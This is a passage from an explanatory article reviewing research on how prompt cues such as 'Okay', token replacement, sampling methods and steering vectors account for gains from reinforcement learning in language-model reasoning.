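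Expressions of certainty are more revealing, because their meaning suggests that an answer is right while the contexts they usually appear in suggest otherwise. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, added 50 different phrases to trivia questions, so that the model had to complete a sentence such as "I'm certain it's". GPT-3 was less accurate after confident phrases (40% on average) than after hedged ones (47%), the opposite of what we would expect if it took the words at face value. On one set of questions, "I'm certain it's" gave 42% and "I would need to double check but maybe it's" gave 56%. Phrases that presuppose the truth, such as "We realize it's", caused most of the drop in accuracy. The gap was smaller in GPT-4, which scored 79% after confident phrases and 82% after hedged ones.

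Zhou and colleagues looked for a cause by counting such phrases in posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The confident phrases "I'm sure" and "It must be" appeared 280 times per million words in questions, but only 104 times in answers. The hedged phrases "It could be" and "Maybe it's" appeared 222 times in questions and 436 times in answers. If questions and answers made up equal amounts of the text, about 27% of the confident phrases and 66% of the hedged ones would come from answers. People asking for help write things like "I'm sure it's a simple error", while people who know the solution often soften it with "I think this should work for you".

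The same explanation may apply to "100%". Zhou and colleagues read 100 uses of it in these posts and found that 44 were negated, as in "not always 100% reliable". Accuracy usually peaked when the phrase in the prompt expressed between 70% and 90% certainty, and fell at 100%.

These counts fit the idea that a phrase leads a model to produce the kind of text that usually surrounds it in training data, but the evidence is only correlational. The posts came from a public collection of training text, not from the data OpenAI used for GPT-3. Zhou and colleagues didn't retrain a model on altered posts, so something else about the confident phrases may have lowered accuracy.

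### Finding a cue without an answer key

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, a paper from October 2026, established that missing connection by editing training data. Its researchers worked mainly with Olmo-3-7B, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has released its training data and intermediate checkpoints. They first identified which openings help a base model to reason, without using any correct answers.

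The search program first finds the 20 openings of one or two tokens that the base model is most likely to write, averaged over 30 training problems. It then prefills each opening and samples 16 responses to each problem. It chooses the opening whose final answers agree most, provided that the opening doesn't cause many more responses to end without an answer.

Entropy measures how much the responses disagree. If all 16 responses to a problem give 77, the entropy is 0 bits. If half give 77 and half give 78, it is 1 bit, and if all 16 differ, it is 4 bits. For Olmo-3-7B, the chosen cue lowered the average entropy from 1.46 bits to 0.44. Agreement was a good guide to accuracy here, although a model can make the same mistake every time. In a test of 500 openings against the correct answers, the chosen cue's accuracy was within 1.1 percentage points of the best.

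The cue for Olmo-3-7B is a full stop, a blank line and then "Okay". It includes the full stop because the prompt ends without one, and the model tends to finish the sentence before answering. For Qwen3-14B, a base model from Alibaba, the search found "Alright" followed by a comma.

Both cues had large effects on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Olmo-3-7B's pass@1 rose from 42% to 78%, while a version the Allen Institute trained by zero-RL scored 75%. Qwen3-14B rose from 72% to 87%, the same as its RL-trained version. The match was less close elsewhere. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the cue raised Olmo-3-7B from 12% to 23%, but the RL-trained version reached 35%.

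Olmo-3-7B solved 94% of the MATH-500 problems at least once in 16 attempts without the cue, and 95% with it. On this test, the cue therefore mainly made the model more likely to solve problems it could already solve.

Accuracy depended on the choice of words, with ten random openings scoring between 27% and 47%. An automated search with access to the correct answers found "Let's analyze the problem carefully", which reached 67%, so an explicit statement about being careful worked less well than "Okay". The blank line alone reached 77%, nearly as good as the full cue, because the model followed it with "Okay" 95% of the time. A single line break, which often led to "Answer" or "Problem", reached only 26%.

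### What reinforcement learning did to the cues

If good openings account for much of the gain from reinforcement learning, training should make them more common. Training each base model for 300 steps of GRPO, with a reward for correct answers and no KL penalty, raised the probability of its cue from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo-3-7B and from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen3-14B. Both cues already had a clear base rate before this training, so it amplified an existing behaviour.

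They then compared the next-token probabilities of the base and RL-trained models after identical text. The KL divergence was largest at the first two tokens of the response and small from then on. But small differences can add up over thousands of tokens, so they also tested the opening directly by letting one model start a response and the other finish it:

| Opening written by | Rest written by | Olmo-3-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 |
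|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 42% |
| Base model | RL-trained model | 44% |
| RL-trained model | RL-trained model | 75% |
| RL-trained model | Base model | 78% |

The base model did as well as the RL-trained model once it had the right opening, and the RL-trained model lost most of its advantage without that opening. In another test, the researchers changed a single weight matrix in the base model so that it would write the opening on its own for about 95% of prompts. This recovered most of the gain without any reinforcement learning.

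The learned opening can also depend on the wording of the prompt. A larger model, Olmo-3-32B, was trained by reinforcement learning with one prompt and scored 90% on MATH-500 with that prompt. It scored 54% with a differently worded prompt, and 92% when the cue was added to that second prompt. The base model, before reinforcement learning, scored 91.5% with the second prompt and the cue. Reinforcement learning had therefore taught the larger model to begin well with the training prompt, but much of the benefit was lost when the wording changed.

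### Is the cue just a way to get longer answers?

Responses that begin with "Okay" tend to be longer. For Olmo-3-7B, opening with "Okay" raised the average length from about 4,800 tokens to 6,700. Longer reasoning can improve accuracy by itself, so the researchers ran several checks on whether length explained the improvement.

With some other openings, the model wrote responses about twice as long as with the cue but scored lower than it did with no cue. The researchers also cut off every response at several fixed lengths and counted only the answers given by that point. The cue was ahead from 1,000 tokens onwards and matched the RL-trained model's accuracy with about half as many tokens.

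Another way to spend more tokens is to sample several responses without a cue and take the most common answer. Olmo-3-7B needed nine such responses, and 6.7 times as many tokens, to match a single response with the cue. Qwen3-14B needed 18 responses and 8.7 times as many tokens. Extra length may contribute to a cue's effect, but these comparisons show that it isn't the whole explanation.

### Turning "chicken" into a cue

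The Olmo cue probably comes from the synthetic reasoning traces in Olmo-3-7B's mid-training data, 83% of which open with "Okay". To test whether the word gets its effect from its association with these traces, the researchers started from the checkpoint at the end of pretraining and repeated part of mid-training on three versions of the same data. Each run used 10 billion tokens, a tenth of the original amount, with the same document order and random seed.

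The first version left the text unchanged. In the second, a program replaced "okay" with "chicken" wherever it occurred. The third kept this replacement and also gave "Okay" a new role: in a collection of short questions and answers, the program changed the label "Question:" at the start of a paragraph to "Okay,". The researchers then prefilled different openings and measured accuracy on MATH-500:

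| Opening supplied | Original data | "Okay" becomes "chicken" | "Question:" also becomes "Okay," |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| "Okay" | 31.9% | 38.3% | 0.2% |
| "Chicken" | 2.4% | 37.2% | 40.1% |
| "Hmm" | 30.4% | 37.5% | 40.2% |

With the original data, a model that had to start its response with "Chicken" tended to write about chickens. When asked to factor an algebraic expression, it invented a problem about chicken nuggets. After the replacement, it wrote "Chicken, so I need to factor the expression" and solved the problem. It still completed "A chicken is a" with "bird", so it had kept the word's ordinary meaning.

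"Okay" kept its effect after the first edit, although the mid-training data no longer contained the word. The edit cut the probability that the model would choose "Okay" after the blank line from 0.15 to about 0.0000005, but when the researchers supplied the word, the model continued much as it had before the edit. They suggest this is because "Okay" already improved accuracy at the end of pretraining, before the model saw the mid-training traces. Removing a word from a late stage of training therefore may not remove what the model learned about it earlier.

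Giving "Okay" a competing role was much more effective. The model now treated it as the start of a new question, so it wrote and answered a different algebra question instead of factoring the expression. "Chicken" still led to correct solutions in the same model, so the second edit had not damaged its ability to reason.

Accuracy without a cue also rose, from 14% to 23% after one edit and 27% after the other. The edited models were more likely to open with a solution on their own, but the researchers did not establish why. The edits therefore affected more than the words they targeted, although this rise is too small to explain the changes in the "Chicken" and "Okay" results.

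#### Repeating the edits

The low scores in these experiments reflect the short training runs and a tighter limit on response length. When the researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" in all 100 billion tokens of mid-training, the cue "Chicken" scored 77% on MATH-500, compared with 18% in the unedited model. The cue "Okay" scored 75%.

The result also held in SmolLM3-3B, a smaller model for which reasoning traces made up only 0.55% of the tokens in the final stage of training. Changing fewer than 1,500 openings and paragraph starts raised accuracy with "Chicken" from 1.1% to 11.7%. Replacing the label on ordinary questions with "Okay," then reduced accuracy with "Okay" from 19% to 2% when the word followed a blank line. In a version with more traces, "Okay" still worked after the marker that opens a reasoning trace, so the model had learned an association with the word in a particular position.

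"Hmm" is harder to explain because it worked about as well as "Okay" despite opening only 13 of the 148,607 traces in the Olmo data. By the arithmetic above, a rare word can be a strong cue if it is even rarer elsewhere. "Hmm" also occurs in the middle of this kind of reasoning, and the model may have learned to group similar words together. The experiments don't distinguish between these possibilities.

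#### "Think duck duck goose"

The researchers made a similar edit to the best-known reasoning instruction, replacing "step by step" with "duck duck goose", the name of a children's game, throughout the 10-billion-token dataset. They then started the prompt with either "Think step by step" or "Think duck duck goose", without prefilling any of the response. Accuracy with the new instruction rose from 6% to 17%, slightly above the 15% that the same model reached with the old one.

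This supports the idea that "Let's think step by step" works partly because of the text that surrounds the phrase in training data. It is weaker evidence that the phrase's meaning is irrelevant. Words get their meanings from how people use them, and in the edited data "duck duck goose" appeared wherever "step by step" used to, so one could reasonably say that the model had learned a synonym. The edit does show that the original words were not essential, and that a model can learn the replacement from a fairly small amount of text late in training.

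### What changes inside the model

If a cue makes a response resemble a certain kind of document, the model's internal activity should show some sign of this. The researchers collected hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent the text at a given layer of the network, from about 12,700 training documents. For each hidden state in a response, they found the ten most similar in this collection and noted the source of each.

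At "Okay", 92% of these neighbours came from reasoning traces, compared with 59% for responses without a cue. A smaller difference remained a thousand tokens later. "To" moved the hidden states towards textbook-like mathematics, and the responses contained phrases such as "First, we need to find". Expressions of checking appeared in 97% of the responses with "Okay" and in only 5% of those with "To". "Answer" moved the hidden states towards short questions and answers, and the response was usually a single line.

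After the "chicken" edit, the share of neighbours from reasoning traces rose from 36% to 79% for responses beginning with "Chicken", in line with their accuracy. These measurements show similarity, but they don't show that particular documents caused a response. Similarity also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The opening "Problem" moved the hidden states towards documents about how to plan a solution. The model then often wrote a plan without carrying it out, and its accuracy was 6%.

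Cues work best early in a response. The researchers inserted "Okay" at the start of different paragraphs and let the model continue. Accuracy was about 70% when the word opened the first or second paragraph, compared with 38% without a cue. When it opened the third to sixth paragraphs, accuracy fell to between 23% and 30%, lower than with no cue. The hidden states moved towards reasoning traces at every position, but the change lasted only when the cue came early. In terms of the mixture, earlier paragraphs are also evidence about the kind of document, and by the third paragraph there may be too much of this evidence for one word to outweigh.

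### How far the results extend

The search found no effective cue for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. With the prompt used for Olmo, the grading program could find no answer in 94% of its responses, and the best opening tested reached only 2% accuracy. With four worked examples in the prompt, its accuracy was 19%, and every cue lowered it. These results fit the idea that cues are learned associations, since Llama's training data may have lacked the right ones, but Llama may also be less able to solve the problems. Cues also made little difference to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which writes full solutions without them.

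The comparisons with reinforcement learning all come from zero-RL, and longer, multi-stage training may add abilities that no opening phrase could elicit from the base model. The researchers also didn't report applying reinforcement learning to the models trained on edited data. They showed that editing the data can create a cue and that reinforcement learning makes natural cues more common, but not that reinforcement learning would also make an artificial cue like "Chicken" more common.

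The traced associations come mostly from synthetic text. Olmo's traces include output from the reasoning models QwQ and Gemini, and this text repeatedly pairs the same few openings with long, careful work. "Okay" may therefore have come from other models' output. Human writing is more varied, and in it the link between a phrase and the quality of what follows is probably weaker.

These experiments don't show that phrases preceding accurate statements in human writing have the same effect, though there are some hints that they do. "Okay" already helped Olmo at the end of pretraining, but recent web text also contains a lot of AI writing. The Stack Exchange counts are the closest evidence because those posts predate the wide use of chatbots, but Zhou and colleagues did not edit the posts and retrain a model. A direct test would be to replace the hedges in human answers with an arbitrary phrase,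 train one model on the original posts and another on the edited ones, and check whether the new phrase improved accuracy only in the second model.

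## Which parts of a response does reinforcement learning change?

In the cue experiments, an RL-trained Olmo model lost most of its advantage on MATH-500 when the base model wrote the first two tokens of each response. This suggests that reinforcement learning mainly changes how a response begins. *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, a paper from the same month, tested this idea with a different model on harder problems and found that more than half of the gain came from choices after the opening.

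### Borrowing tokens from the trained model

The researchers applied zero-RL to Qwen3-4B-Base, a fairly small base model, using GRPO on competition mathematics. They then tested it on 120 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) of 2022 to 2025, with 16 responses per problem and a limit of 8,192 tokens per response. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. It also changed the style of the responses. The use of "Wait" rose from 0.3 to 5.7 times per response, and the average number of different openings among 16 responses to the same problem fell from 15.6 to 3.2.

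To find out which changes mattered, the researchers wrote a decoding program called RL-replace. At every step, both models read the text so far and compute their most probable next token. If the two tokens are the same, the program samples the next token from the base model. If they differ, it writes the RL-trained model's token. Suppose the response so far ends in a total, and the base model's top choice is the symbol for a new heading while the trained model's is "Wait". The program writes "Wait", and the base model continues from there.

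The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but pass@1 rose from 10.00% to 18.44%, compared with 19.32% for the trained model alone. This recovered 90.5% of the gain from RL (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%). On MATH-500, RL-replace recovered the whole gain for this model and 87% to 89% of the gain for Llama-3.2-3B and a larger Qwen model. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) had earlier reported a similar result from swapping tokens between Qwen2.5-32B and two RL-trained versions of it wherever their predictions differed by more than a threshold.

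All 1,920 RL-replace responses on the AIME problems began with "Alright", usually in place of "To" or "Assistant". Prefilling "Alright" and letting the base model write the rest raised pass@1 to 13.2%, which recovered 35% of the gain. Part of this benefit may have little to do with reasoning, because a base model that begins with "Assistant" is probably continuing the prompt's chat format, and almost any ordinary opening would prevent that.

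The later replacements added another 5.2 points, or 56% of the gain. Some of this could have come from picking a top-ranked token instead of sampling. To check, the researchers kept the "Alright" opening and used the base model's top token wherever the two models disagreed. This added only 1.5 points, so most of the later benefit depended on the trained model's choices. The researchers did not test the later replacements without the opening, and the effects of the two may partly depend on each other.

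### How 4% of the tokens can redirect a response

RL-replace responses averaged 6,217 tokens, close to the RL-trained model's 6,504 and nearly twice the base model's 3,248. The base model generated almost all of the tokens in the RL-replace responses, but each token taken from the RL-trained model became part of the context for the tokens after it.

One 2025 AIME problem is to count the pairs of integers x and y between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The equation factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y) = 0, which gives two families of 67 and 51 pairs. Both include (0, 0), so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117. The base model failed in all 16 attempts. In one RL-replace response, it had reached 118 and was about to start a new heading when the program inserted "Wait" from the trained model. The response then checked whether the families overlapped, found the shared pair and gave 117.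 The trained model supplied 84 of the response's 2,085 tokens.

Questioning the right assumption doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In a geometry problem, a borrowed "Wait" led to the question of whether the diagonals of a rhombus had to lie along the axes. They didn't, but the rest of the response still relied on that assumption and reached the wrong answer.

Most replacements changed much less. The researchers classified 9,099 of them in 38 successful responses to problems that the base model had failed 16 times. About 75% swapped one ordinary word for another, such as "maybe" for "perhaps", and 12% changed the mathematical formatting. Only 2% involved opening or pause words. Another 2% changed a number, which happened roughly five times per response. Some of these changes corrected a value that the problem's conditions ruled out, so the trained model contributed some mathematical content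 as well as style. In a long response, 4% of the tokens is about 250, enough to convey several ideas.

A few changes can greatly increase how often a model succeeds. Suppose a solution depends on five choices, and the base model makes each one correctly 30% of the time. The base model can already produce the whole solution, but it will do so in only 0.3<sup>5</sup> of its responses, or about one in 400. If reinforcement learning raises each probability to 90%, the model will succeed 59% of the time.

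The borrowed token at each replaced position was by definition not the base model's first choice, but it could have been its second or third. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as reordering tokens that the base model already favours, at a small number of positions where it is uncertain. The base model's probabilities give a good indication of where these positions are, though it is harder to know which token to write there. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, a small classifier that used only the base model's predictions ranked a position with a large KL divergence between the models above another position 97% to 98% of the time.

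*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* also reports a way to learn these choices with far less computing than reinforcement learning. It fine-tunes the base model only at positions where the model is uncertain, using contrasts between the model's own responses. The resulting model matches RL-trained models on mathematics. This suggests that gains of this kind don't require full reinforcement learning, though the base model still needs some training to make the choices reliably.

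Token replacement compares two finished models, so it can't show how the differences between them arose. Reinforcement learning may have amplified each preference from a clear presence in the base model, or built it up gradually from almost nothing. The hybrid also has abilities that neither model has alone. For instance, it kept more of the base model's variety than the trained model did, and solved more problems with 256 attempts at each.

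### Why inserting "Wait" by rule fails

Forcing the base model to write "Wait", as the trained model often does, lowered its accuracy. One rule forced the word whenever the base model started a new heading directly after a formula, and pass@1 fell from 10.0% to 4.5%. A similar rule for "Re", the start of words such as "Re-examining", lowered it to 4.3%. Making "Re" more probable without forcing it gave a pass@1 of about 8.5%, a drop no larger than the usual variation between runs.

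Another rule inserted "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's five most probable next tokens, and scored 6.3%. All 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong, although the RL-trained model averages almost six uses of "Wait" per response. This result may exaggerate the harm done by the insertions, because a response that already contains mistakes may trigger the rule more often.

A fixed rule can't distinguish a total that needs checking from an ordinary change of topic, and a forced pause can interrupt a solution that was going well. The word's frequency therefore explains little of its value. But these results only cover simple rules, and a learned rule for when to pause might do better.

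### Sharpening the base model's own distribution

A popular explanation of reinforcement learning is that it sharpens the base model, which means making its probable responses even more probable and its improbable ones rarer. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested whether sharpening could replace training altogether. Their method, power sampling, leaves the weights unchanged and draws a whole response y with probability

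p(y)<sup>α</sup> / Σ<sub>y′</sub> p(y′)<sup>α</sup>,

where p is the base model's distribution and the sum runs over all possible responses. They used α = 4, so a response that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

Power sampling is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty when the reward is the response's own log-probability. The optimum of KL-penalised training multiplies the base probability p of each response by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Since p<sup>α</sup> = p · exp((α − 1) ln p), power sampling gives the same optimum with r = ln p and β = 1/(α − 1). It therefore favours responses that are likely under the base model, whether or not they are correct, and can only help where likely responses tend to be correct.

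Power sampling takes into account the possible continuations of each opening. Lowering the temperature, the usual way to make sampling less random, sharpens each next-token distribution separately. Suppose one possible response begins with "List" and has probability 0.4, while three begin with "Perhaps" and have probability 0.2 each. With α = 4, power sampling compares 0.4<sup>4</sup> with 3 × 0.2<sup>4</sup> and chooses "List" 84% of the time. Sampling at the corresponding low temperature compares only the first tokens, 0.4<sup>4</sup> with 0.6<sup>4</sup>, and chooses "List" 16% of the time.

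Nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible responses, so Karan and Du approximate the distribution with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard statistical method. The program writes a block of text, picks a random position in the text so far and rewrites everything from there on. It then calculates the ratio of the new version's sharpened probability to the old version's, corrected for how likely each was to be proposed. If the ratio is at least 1, the program accepts the new version. Otherwise, it accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio. After ten attempts, it adds the next block. On MATH-500, this method used almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary generation.

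With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, power sampling raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 49.6% to 74.8%, close to the 78.5% the model reached after GRPO. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, power sampling scored 57.3%, above GRPO's 53.7%. But simply lowering the temperature raised accuracy on MATH-500 to 69.0%, so power sampling added only about six points there.

#### Results on the AIME

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* compared power sampling with ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6, which already sharpens the model's distribution somewhat. On MATH-500, power sampling raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 84.4%. On the AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, power sampling and ordinary sampling both scored 10.0%. On the 2025 problems, power sampling scored 13.8% and ordinary sampling 9.6%, but greedy decoding reached 13.3% with a single run. With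 the larger Qwen3-8B-Base, power sampling scored lower than greedy decoding on both sets of AIME problems.

One reason may be that probable text is less likely to be correct on hard problems. The base model attempted the problem about pairs of whole numbers 16 times. Its most common answer was 168, and it never gave the correct answer, 117. Sharpening a distribution like this can easily favour a wrong answer. Probable text can also be repetitive. Power sampling raised the share of AIME responses that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share without a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%.

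The approximation may also be at fault. Karan and Du limited responses to 3,072 tokens, in 16 blocks of 192. The AIME test allowed 8,192 tokens but kept 16 blocks and ten attempts per block, so each block was much longer, and Karan and Du note that longer blocks need more attempts. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) also criticise choosing rewrite positions at random, because most of the effort then goes to stretches of text where the next token is almost certain. A later paper with the same main title as Karan and Du's, *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), likewise moves the rewriting to decision points.

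Choosing better positions to rewrite didn't help in the AIME test, however. When the researchers rewrote text only where their classifier predicted a large difference between the models, pass@1 was 9.8%. *Power-SMC* (2026) presents a different sampler that is 7 to 40 times faster, but its four benchmarks didn't include the AIME. The results so far count against the claim that this form of sharpening explains the gain on hard problems, though a more accurate sampler could still give different results.

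### Why a fixed opening matched reinforcement learning elsewhere

The table compares the results of the cue experiments and the AIME experiment, which seem to conflict on how much effect an opening can have. The last row comes from *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, and the others from *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*.

| Base model and opening | Test | Base model | With opening | After RL | Share of gain |
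|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B, "Okay" | MATH-500 | 42.2% | 77.9% | 75.0% | 109% |
| Olmo-3-7B, "Okay" | AIME 2024 | 12.0% | 23.3% | 35.2% | 49% |
| Qwen3-14B, "Alright," | AIME 2024 | 10.1% | 30.0% | 26.6% | 121% |
| Qwen3-4B, "To determine" | MATH-500 | 54.9% | 71.5% | 75.4% | 81% |
| Qwen3-4B, "Alright" | AIME 2022–2025 | 10.0% | 13.2% | 19.3% | 35% |

Problem difficulty explains part of the disagreement. Olmo's cue recovered the whole gain on MATH-500 but only half of it on the AIME. Difficulty can't explain all of it, because Qwen3-14B's cue matched reinforcement learning on the AIME too. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, but the cues recovered similar shares of the gain on the 2025 exam, 60% for Olmo and 96% for Qwen3-14B.

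The quality of the reinforcement learning also differed. Both groups trained Qwen3-4B-Base, but the version from the cue experiments, trained on the MATH dataset, scored 14.8% on the 2024 AIME, while the other paper's version scored 23.1% with a much tighter token limit. This comparison is rough because the prompts differed, but an opening can match a weaker training run more easily.

"Alright", which the researchers took from the RL-trained model's habits, may also have been a poor choice for this model. The cue search, which looks for agreement between answers, selected "To determine" for Qwen3-4B-Base, and "Alright" was not among its 20 candidates. That search used a prompt without chat markers, so "To determine" might not have worked in the AIME test either. "Alright" recovered 35%, but a better opening could have recovered more.

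The token limit is a less convincing explanation. The AIME test allowed only 8,192 tokens, compared with 31,744 in the cue experiments, and if a cue leads to long reasoning, that reasoning needs room to finish. But the RL-trained model had the same limit, and Olmo's cue had matched the accuracy of reinforcement learning on MATH-500 with about half as many tokens.

The strength of the training run, the choice of opening, and difficulty therefore seem the most likely reasons. Separating them would require running the cue search and RL-replace on the same pair of models, with the same prompt and token limit.

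### Steering the base model from inside

In RL-replace, the trained model writes the decisive tokens. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, asked whether the base model could write them itself, given a signal about what kind of step to take next. They used steering vectors, lists of numbers added to a model's internal activity while the model generates text.

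The researchers first sorted sentences from a reasoning model's traces into categories, usually 5 to 15. To do this, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that reconstructs the model's hidden state for each sentence from only a few features. They grouped sentences with the same dominant feature into a category and used a language model to describe what those sentences had in common, such as checking an intermediate result or setting a subgoal.

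For each category, they then trained a steering vector to make the base model more likely to write the reasoning model's next token where the two models disagreed. During the test, both models read the same text. When the models disagreed about the next token, the reasoning model's hidden state determined the category, and the program added the matching vector to the base model's activations. The base model then wrote the next token.

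For four models trained by zero-RL, this hybrid recovered about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base model and the reasoning model, averaged over three sets of mathematics problems. The program steered only 5% to 12% of the tokens. With the largest pair, based on Qwen2.5-32B, the hybrid raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 61% to 82%, which closed 60% of the gap to the RL-trained model's 96%. On the easier GSM8K problems, it closed 94% of the gap.

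In control experiments on two of the RL-trained pairs, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap on MATH-500 and GSM8K. Choosing a random category at each position reduced this to 20–28%, and replacing the vectors with random ones of the same size made the hybrid worse than the base model. So a general disturbance of the network can't explain the gains.

The method worked much less well for four models that had learned to reason by fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's traces, recovering 11% on average. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use operations it already has, while fine-tuning on another model's traces also teaches new ones.

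The contrast in the averages is partly misleading because the fine-tuned models were often much better than the RL-trained ones. At 1.5 billion weights, for example, the fine-tuned model scored 93% on MATH-500 and the RL-trained one 59%, so the hybrid had a much larger gap to close for the fine-tuned model. The comparison is fairer at 32 billion weights, where both reasoning models started from Qwen2.5-32B and scored above 95%. Even there, the hybrid recovered 60% of the gap for the RL-trained model but only 15% for the fine-tuned one.

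"Knows how to reason" also somewhat overstates the base model's part. The steering vectors were trained on the reasoning model's tokens, and the hybrid uses that model at every step. The experiment shows that a few simple signals can produce much of the improved reasoning in the base model, but not that the base model could generate those signals. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low recovery for fine-tuned models might also reflect a failure to find good vectors.

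#### A signal that only the reasoning model acts on

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking, where a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. They compared Llama-3.1-8B, a base model, with a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's reasoning traces. GPT-4o marked the sentences that began backtracking in 300 traces. The researchers ran the base model on the same traces and averaged its internal activity over the tokens shortly before each of these sentences. They subtracted its average activity elsewhere to get a direction that they could add to either model as a steering vector.

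Adding the direction to the reasoning model made words such as "wait" and "hmm" much more common, but adding it to the base model had no such effect. The same calculation on the reasoning model's activity gave a similar direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. That direction didn't make the base model backtrack either. The base model thus already represented something relevant to backtracking, but only the reasoning model responded to it by backtracking.

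The direction was more effective than random noise or directions associated with other kinds of sentence, and it did more than raise the probability of "wait" in the output. It is unclear what the direction represents. In a summary of the work, Ward and colleagues report inconclusive attempts to identify it with something like uncertainty. The direction was also active in much of the text where no backtracking occurred, so it can be only part of the mechanism.

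This result comes from one model fine-tuned on examples and may not hold for reinforcement learning. The model lacked the link between the signal and the behaviour before fine-tuning, which fits Venhoff and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning on examples adds something new. It also fits the result of the cue search, which found no effective opening for the same base model. Olmo's base model did check its work after the right opening, so the link may be missing only in models whose training data contained few reasoning traces.

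### One dominant direction in the weights

The changes to the weights are also simpler than they might be. A model contains hundreds of weight matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, subtracted each matrix in the base model from its counterpart after training to get the change ΔW. They then split this change into a sum of simple parts,

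ΔW = Σ<sub>i</sub> σ<sub>i</sub> u<sub>i</sub> v<sub>i</sub><sup>T</sup>,

in order of their size σ<sub>i</sub>. Each part is a rank-one matrix. The first one turns an input x into σ<sub>1</sub>(v<sub>1</sub> · x)u<sub>1</sub>, which means that it measures how strongly one pattern v<sub>1</sub> is present in the input and adds a matching amount of one other pattern u<sub>1</sub> to the output. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, this takes about 8,000 numbers to describe instead of almost 17 million.

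Cai and colleagues kept only this first part of every change, enlarged it to the size of the full change and added it to the base model. In tests on eight models, the resulting model was on average about 99% as accurate as the fully trained one. Their abstract describes this as recovering 99% of the gain, which is slightly different. If training raises accuracy from 70% to 85%, a model that is 99% as accurate as the trained one scores 84.2% and has recovered 94% of the gain.

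The dominant part also changed almost linearly over much of the training, so Cai and colleagues could predict later versions from early ones. Models fine-tuned on examples showed neither pattern. Their weights changed 10 to 100 times as much, and recovering their performance required many more parts.

Such a simple change may do more than bring out existing abilities. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) froze Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and trained a rank-one addition to each weight matrix on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. On three reasoning benchmarks, this recovered 73% to 90% of the improvement from fine-tuning all the weights. Fine-tuning on examples can therefore also work through rank-one changes when the training method allows nothing else. The number of directions measures how compactly a network can store a change, and a compact change can still connect existing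 representations to produce behaviour the base model rarely or never showed.

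## Where does a reasoning model's "wait" come from?

Writing "wait" is probably the best-known habit of reasoning models. Researchers often treat the word as a sign that a model is reconsidering, as *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) does. But the word and actual rechecking can each occur without the other, so they may come from different stages of training.

### Checking before reinforcement learning

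Two months after DeepSeek reported an "aha moment" in R1-Zero, Liu, Chen and colleagues (*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, 2025) looked for the same behaviour in DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero started from. They gave it 500 competition problems in R1-Zero's prompt template, and it questioned or rechecked earlier steps in a fair number of its responses. In a response about Pascal's triangle, it wrote, "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again."

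Liu and colleagues counted such responses only when both a keyword search and a language model judge identified them. They left "wait" off the keyword list because it produced too many false positives. Their results therefore show that R1-Zero's base model could write "wait", but not how often it did.

*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) looked at an even earlier stage, using 40 checkpoints from the training of the OLMo-2 base models. The study gave each checkpoint a question and a worked solution with a planted mistake, added "Wait," and let the model continue. A checkpoint trained on only 198 billion tokens continued one solution with "we forgot the cow! So the answer is 8."

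The 40 checkpoints and six question sets gave 240 combinations, and the models recovered from at least one planted mistake in 231 of them. This is weak evidence, since a single recovery was enough to count and some sets contained thousands of questions. Better evidence is that accuracy rose fairly steadily with the amount of compute used in pretraining. The models had more trouble correcting their own mistakes. On questions that every checkpoint of the same size had first got wrong, they corrected at least one mistake in 154 of the 240 combinations.

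The researchers also varied the words after the planted mistake. On a set of school-level word problems, accuracy was lowest with no added words and highest with "Wait, I made a mistake". Accuracy with "Wait," alone fell in between, and closely followed the formula

accuracy with "Wait," = e · B + (1 − e) · A,

where e is how often the model went on to acknowledge a mistake, B is its accuracy when told that there was one, and A is its accuracy with no added words when it acknowledged nothing. For example, with e = 0.4, B = 0.6 and A = 0.2, the formula gives 0.36. "Wait," therefore helped to the extent that the model responded to it by admitting an error, and e increased during pretraining.

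In these tests, however, the researchers wrote the "Wait," themselves. The results show that a base model can respond to the word by checking its work, but not whether it would write the word unprompted.

### Following the word through training

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, sampled solutions to MATH-500 problems from 120 models and counted how often each model wrote "wait". They treated the word as absent if a model used it less than once per 20,000 tokens.

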